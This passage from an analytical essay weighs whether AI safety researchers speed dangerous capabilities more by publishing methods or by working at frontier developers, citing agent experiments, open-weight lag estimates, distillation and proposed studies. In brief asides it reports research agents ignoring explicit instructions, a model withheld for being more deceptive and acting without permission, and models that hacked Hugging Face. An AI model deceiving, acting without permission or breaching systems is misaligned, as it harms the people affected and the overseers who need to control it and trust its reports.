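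The newer models are also better at research in general, so their advantage doesn't isolate the effect of publication. They might have beaten 15% without knowing the method, and the older models might have done badly even with a description of it if their difficulty was running the experiments rather than coming up with the idea. Differences in ability can be this large, since GPT-5.6 Sol achieved more than seven times as much of the gain as Fable 5 when neither knew the method.

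The startup Prime Intellect also found large gaps between models. People had already cut the number of steps needed to train a small language model from 3,290 to 2,600, and Prime Intellect asked agents without internet access to reduce it further. This time Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 5, did far better than the rest, so a model's rank in one such test is a poor predictor of its rank in another. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked best resembled published ones. Even without internet access, agents can draw on papers in their training data. Publishing a method may therefore make it available to every developer that uses a later model, even if none of its staff read the paper.

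A third test gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in unpublished work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents ignored explicit instructions, including limits on paper length. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

Together, these tests weaken the argument that a researcher may as well publish because AI would soon find her method anyway. They also suggest that a talented employee still gives a developer ideas that its agents can't. But the tests used modest budgets and publicly available models, while a frontier developer can run thousands of agents on better models, with experts to direct them. Its agents could already rediscover methods much faster.

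### How far open-weight models trail

Leading developers disclose little about how they train their models, yet developers that release their models' weights are only months behind them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of the lag. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another, from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

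| Date of estimate | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Understanding furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

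The later figures are higher, but they come from different tests, so they don't establish that the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag would then be nearly eight months, although some of the difference may arise because testers run open models through outside services that worsen their performance. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

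Some dangerous abilities already become generally available within a few months of their first demonstration. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence on AI systems that find flaws in real software and prove that the flaws are genuine. Open-weight models could do both without human help within months of the first systems that could.

A lag can also look small or large depending on how people measure ability. If the leading model completes 99.9% of its tasks and a follower completes 99%, their scores are almost equal, but the follower fails ten times as often. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that followers whose computing power grows more slowly still converge with the leader on any score that has a maximum. On measures without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader may stay ahead forever. A narrow gap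 on an ordinary test therefore gives little reason for comfort or alarm about long, complicated attacks.

The lag puts a rough limit on one harm from publication, which is helping followers catch up. If followers are four to eight months behind while the leaders keep most methods secret, full disclosure could hardly advance them by more than that. It would advance them less, because they would still have fewer chips and would need months to train a new model. The limit is somewhat higher if the leaders have much stronger unreleased models. The short lag also doesn't show that secrecy is useless, since nobody knows how short it would be if the leaders published everything.

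### Copying outputs and hiring staff

Developers behind the leaders have ways to catch up that don't involve papers. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether these could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Researchers gossip and change employers. Developers also work out how a rival's product was probably made, and knowing that it can be done helps them. For example, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had disclosed little by then. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with a new kind of model, and others then reverse-engineer the advance and catch up.

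Ho doubts that gossip, job changes and reverse engineering favour followers much, because leaders learn from followers in the same ways and can pay more for staff. He estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral spreads what she knows, but many people also bring knowledge from universities to the leading companies.

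Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers more. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Ho calculates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from Claude, whereas about four billion were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models. From patchy evidence, he guesses that copying can increase a follower's effective computing power several-fold, but not tenfold.

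Copying has limits. Very small models can't learn everything a large one can do, and copied models may do well on tests without being as good at other tasks. Leading developers can keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, still use much more computing power on experiments than on training their final models, which they would have little reason to do if they could get complete recipes from rivals.

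The harm from copied outputs and staff moves counts as an effect of employment, and it could be substantial. If copying Claude makes a follower's computing power four times as effective, that equals the combined effect of 28 papers that each save 5% of computing power. But about 1,000 researchers might share the credit for Claude, so each would be responsible for about a thirty-fifth of one such paper. A professor who publishes one method that actually saves 5% could therefore help followers more than a typical Anthropic researcher does through Claude's outputs, although few professors publish such a method.

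## Studies that would show which does more harm

An ideal experiment would assign safety researchers at random to frontier developers or universities, let half of each group publish, and record when dangerous capabilities arrived. Nobody will run it, because researchers choose their own jobs and one person's effect is too small to detect in a whole industry's progress. Six other studies would be more practical, and each could provide part of the answer, but each has a confounder, something else that could produce the same result.

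### Tracing papers into later models

Researchers could draw a random sample of capabilities papers, group them by the authors' employers, and look for each method in the technical reports of later models. For each method they found, they would train a model with and without it and measure how much computing power it saves. If developers adopted methods from universities about as often as methods from Google or OpenAI, with similar savings, publishing would do harm wherever the author works. If nearly all the savings came from frontier developers' papers, outsiders could publish with much less worry. The study could not measure the effect of employees who publish nothing.

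Finding the methods is fairly easy. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 reports on open-weight models and quotes several that credit their sources. The report on Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, credits a 2023 paper for a technique that keeps training stable. Measuring the savings is harder. The reports present 73 design or training choices as new, but only 19 come with a test that changes just that choice and keeps the model's size, data and amount of training fixed. Only one report discloses the data mixture, the amount of data and the computing power together, so outsiders can rarely rebuild a model to run the test themselves.

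Researchers could instead test every method in their own model, at several sizes because some gains grow with scale. Türkoğlu cites a 2021 study that tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that most did not help.

The sample would have to be large. If one paper in 100 contains a method that a later model uses, 200 university papers would contain about two. Language models could do much of the reading. Türkoğlu had two models assess every report separately, and they agreed fairly well. A script checked their quotations against the text. The sample should also include methods that spread without a conference paper. The Muon optimizer, a procedure for adjusting a model's connections during training, came out of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports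 that it later proved useful for much larger models.

The main confounder is fame, because people might adopt Google's methods more often even if its employees don't write more useful papers. Researchers could check this by also testing a random sample of methods that nobody adopted. If the unadopted university methods worked as well as the adopted Google ones, the employer's name would explain much of the difference in adoption.

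### How long private methods stay private

An auditor with confidential access could record when a developer found a method and then measure how long it took someone else to publish it. If others usually published within weeks, a paper by the developer would give rivals little that they would not soon have had anyway. If others took years, a paper would give away a long lead, which would suggest that publication does more harm.

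A long gap would also make the discoverer's job look more important, since without her the company might not have had the method at all. The auditor should record whether each company that caught up had hired anyone from the first company. If companies with such hires had the method within months and the others took years, people spread it by changing jobs, and the harm came from employment.

The auditor must also count the methods that nobody has rediscovered. Suppose a developer has ten private methods. Other researchers publish four of them after two, four, six and eight months, and the remaining six are still secret after 24 months. The average of the four known gaps is five months, but the median for all ten is more than 24 months.

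Leaks could also make rediscovery look faster than it is. An engineer who hears a rumour at a conference and publishes the method three months later looks just like an independent discoverer.

Even without an audit, outsiders can estimate the cost of rediscovering an improvement in small models. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the contest that produced Muon costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, a published 5% gain would save a reader about $12,500. A frontier developer would pay far more to search for improvements at its own scale.

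### DeepMind's embargo

DeepMind delays "strategic" papers by six months. Researchers can measure how long after DeepMind discovers a method its rivals adopt it, and compare the delayed methods with DeepMind's other methods, before and after the rule took effect.

| | Months until rivals adopt it, before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic methods | 8 | 13 | +5 |
| Other methods | 10 | 11 | +1 |

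Something other than the embargo slowed the adoption of all DeepMind's methods by about a month, so the embargo accounts for four of the five months of delay. A result like this would show that rivals rely heavily on papers, which points to publication as the more harmful practice. A result near zero would mean that rivals learn the methods in other ways. They might hire DeepMind's staff, which would point to employment, or find the methods themselves, in which case neither practice matters much.

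To measure whether DeepMind's embargo slows rivals, researchers would need to count from the date a strategic method was discovered, which only DeepMind has. Counting from publication would give the wrong answer. For example, if DeepMind used to publish at once and rivals adopted its methods eight months later, but it now publishes six months after discovery and rivals adopt the methods 13 months after discovery, then adoption takes five months longer than before. Counted from publication, it takes seven months instead of eight, so the embargo would seem to have made rivals faster.

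The comparison also depends on which papers DeepMind chooses to delay. It presumably delays those that competitors want most, and competitors may have begun working harder on those subjects around the time the rule took effect. That would hide some of the embargo's effect. Similar methods from a company without an embargo would make a better comparison, but few leading developers still publish enough to provide one.

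### When safety staff leave

Frontier developers lost several safety researchers in 2026. A study could compare the teams they left with similar teams that lost nobody, and record how long the company took to fill each post, how much safety work the team finished, and whether releases came sooner, later or not at all. A researcher's employment had probably been increasing risk if releases slowed after she left and safety work hardly suffered, and reducing it if the company dropped tests and released models faster.

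This design measures only employment, so its result would have to be compared with an estimate for publication, such as one from the embargo. The cases are also few and varied. Benton moved from Anthropic to METR. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Researchers should analyse firings separately, because a company can choose to fire people whose work it doesn't value.

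Individual release decisions may be more informative than averages. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead with a task without permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the decision. An auditor could ask who designed those tests, who argued for acting on them, and whether the people likely to have been hired in their place would have done the same.

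The design's worst problem is that the events that drove people out also changed what the companies did, so a careless analyst could conclude that losing safety staff makes a company safer. OpenAI put more effort into safety after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. Its safety and alignment work, measured in documented workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company hired people and moved existing researchers into the area. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, as PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

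Studying absences unrelated to a company's conduct would avoid this problem. If the head of a testing team takes parental leave and her colleagues run the same tests and delay the same releases as she would have, she is probably easy to replace, at least for a few months.

### Giving agents a paper at random

AI research agents can stand in for a developer's engineers, and the same model can attempt the same problem hundreds of times. Experimenters could give a paper to some agents, chosen at random, and withhold it from the rest. To compare the paper's effect with an employee's, they could also assign a skilled researcher who doesn't know the paper to direct half the agents in each group. The four resulting groups would match the four boxes of y(E,P).

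Zhao and colleagues provide a suitable measure, the fraction of a known speedup that an agent recovers:

(old training time − agent's training time) / (old training time − training time with the new method)

Suppose a new method cuts a training run from 100 minutes to 80. An agent that gets the run down to 95 minutes has recovered (100 − 95) / (100 − 80) = 25% of the speedup. The table gives invented averages for 20 attempts in each group.

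| What the agents receive | Model that never trained on the paper | Model that trained on the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 60% |
| Paper | 65% | 65% |
| Researcher | 45% | 80% |
| Both | 85% | 85% |

With the first model, the information in the paper adds 40 percentage points and the researcher's labour adds 20, which suggests that publication does more harm. The experiment would need at least this many attempts, because if scores within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the 20-point difference between paper and researcher is about 16 points.

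With the second model, the agents that were supposed to work without the paper had already learned its contents in training, so the experimenters are comparing agents that saw the paper once with agents that saw it twice. The paper is just as useful as before, but it adds only five points in this comparison. The researcher still adds 20, so employment seems to matter more.

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four models to build biological AI tools from either a paper's abstract or the whole paper. For ProteinMPNN, which designs proteins, the models' versions averaged 84.5% of the original tool's performance when built from the abstract and 92.2% when built from the whole paper. But an AI judge saw signs in 17 of the 24 attempts that the models were recalling details they hadn't been given, so the 7.7-point gain may be much smaller than it would be for a paper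 they had never seen. The abstract also reveals the main idea, so a proper test should start the models with only the problem the paper addresses.

Testing AI agents on research from unpublished papers ensures that they haven't memorized the results. AI as Normal Technology calls its test of this kind a "shadow evaluation" because the agents shadow a study that people have already done. The original researchers judged the agents' papers, knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Experiments that measure how long a training run takes avoid this possible bias because they don't need reviewers.

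These studies should measure results at more than one point and on several kinds of problem. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), agents received either a paper or a fuller record of the research that included its dead ends. On one programming task, the agent with the fuller record got its first useful result after 11 minutes, while the agent with the paper took 37 minutes but finished ahead. Extra information can also make agents perform worse. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), agents given the known solution did better at designing rewards but worse at preparing data, because they couldn't write the code that the solution required.

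To convert the result into days, experimenters could let the agents without the paper continue until they caught up. Suppose that takes 55 days longer, and the method is worth 3.3 days to the leading developer, as in the earlier example of a 5% gain. If dangerous capabilities are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, the paper brings them forward by

3.3 × 55 / 1,826 = 0.1 days

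Even a well-controlled version of this experiment would leave out much of what an employee does. A researcher who directs agents for a week doesn't attract recruits, argue about release dates or take secrets to her next job. Even if the paper had the larger effect in the experiment, employment could still do more harm in those other ways.

### Asking developers' staff

Engineers at frontier developers know best which outside papers they used. Researchers could survey them about what changed their work in the past year and compare papers with other sources, such as colleagues who had learned something at a previous employer. If the engineers mostly named papers, that would suggest that publication does more harm than employment, and if they mostly named such colleagues, that would suggest the reverse.

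Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, offer a good model for the questions. They surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, seven months after OpenAI held back GPT-2. One question was whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", and 59% agreed that they should. Zhang and colleagues defined this as the lead and senior authors spending at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing work with some chance of adverse impacts, which could lead them to withhold parts of the research. Respondents were also told to consider how much of researchers' time this would take.

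Most respondents also supported openness. 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of a study's methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry on such questions. Respondents gave these answers three years before ChatGPT, however, and only 17% of those contacted took part, with academics more likely to respond than others.

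A new survey could copy the careful definitions used by Zhang and colleagues. "Changed your work" might mean that someone ran an experiment they would not otherwise have run, or altered a training run they would otherwise have left alone. Zhang and colleagues also kept their survey short by showing each person three randomly chosen items from a list of seven. The new survey could do the same with a list that includes university papers, rivals' papers, released weights, rivals' products, new colleagues and AI agents. Respondents could then mark where each source helped, using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks.

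OpenAI has asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Pre-training staff credited people with all the ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, but said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If OpenAI also asked where those people got their ideas, the answers would show how much they owed to outside papers.

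Researchers could adapt another of OpenAI's questions to compare the value of papers and colleagues. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. If a team would give up 10% to keep using 20 outside papers and 2% to keep one typical colleague, each paper would be worth 0.5% and the colleague would be worth four papers.

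But people are poor judges of what helps them. The Decoder (2026) reported that in March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate that the company's Mythos Preview model had quadrupled their output, and that Anthropic itself thought the true figure was lower. In its *Updated Review* (2026) of the company's February risk report, METR suggested improvements to Anthropic's surveys, including larger samples and finer answer options. Neither would remove the most serious bias, which is that an engineer can safely admit to having read a paper but may get sued for admitting she used her last employer's secrets. The survey would therefore probably exaggerate the importance of papers unless it were truly anonymous.

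### From measurements to harm

The six studies would produce adoption rates, months and percentages. To compare the harm, researchers need to estimate how each practice changes three things: how much sooner the leading developer reaches dangerous capabilities (L), how many days followers' lag shrinks (F), and how many days of safety progress the world gains (S). They can then combine these as

harm = a × L + b × F − c × S

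The weights a, b and c express how much a day of each matters.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the studies find that a typical safety researcher who works at a frontier developer and publishes nothing speeds up the leader by 0.5 days, lengthens followers' lag by 0.4 days and adds 0.2 days of safety progress. A typical one who publishes from a university speeds up the leader by 0.2 days, shortens the lag by 0.5 days and adds 0.1 days of safety progress. The table shows the harm under three sets of weights.

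| Main concern | a, b, c | Employment | Publication | Which does more harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader loses control of its AI | 1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.25 | Employment |
| Less careful followers misuse AI | 0.2, 1, 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.49 | Publication |
| The leader loses control, and safety research is badly needed | 1, 0.2, 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Publication |

For employment, the first row comes from 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.4) − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.32. In the second row, employment does more good than harm because it lengthens the leader's head start. The third row reflects the same concern as the first but gives safety progress four times the weight. This reverses the ranking because the employee in this example contributes twice as much to safety.

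No measurement can determine the weights, because they depend on which catastrophe someone thinks is likely and how much a day of preparation would help. Researchers should report the three effects separately, then, and say where the ranking changes. With a at 1 and c at 0.5, publication does more harm whenever b is above about 0.28. A reader then has to decide only whether a day off the followers' lag matters more than about 28% as much as a day of extra speed for the leader, which is still hard but much easier than guessing the whole answer.

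### What only developers know

Outsiders can run the experiment with agents and trace papers into public reports. Most of the other designs require records that only the developers hold, including the dates of private discoveries, the results of tests with and without each method, the papers managers decided not to publish, and the reasons for release decisions. Some of the developers' records are already quite detailed. Since January 2025, OpenAI has tracked how many experiments its active experimenters run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Now that agents do much of the work, their logs may also show which papers they opened before changing a training run.

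An auditor could compare the dates when a paper appeared, when a new employee arrived, and when the company first tested the method in question. Publication would be the main route by which methods spread if tests tended to begin soon after papers came out, and employment would be if they tended to begin soon after someone arrived from a company that already had the method. The auditor could publish only totals pooled across several developers, for example that 22 of 40 methods followed a paper, nine followed a new hire, and nine came from a developer's own work. A competitor would learn almost nothing from these totals about how to train a model.

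Developers have let outsiders see comparable material. Anthropic gave METR non-public documents for its review of the February risk report. But when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it did so under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. Similar terms would seriously weaken this study, because developers have a stake in the answer. Evidence that employment does more harm would make it harder for them to hire, while evidence against publication would give them a respectable reason for secrecy that already suits them commercially. The auditor and the companies should therefore agree on exactly which totals to publish before anyone sees the data, and the companies should be able to remove trade secrets but not results.
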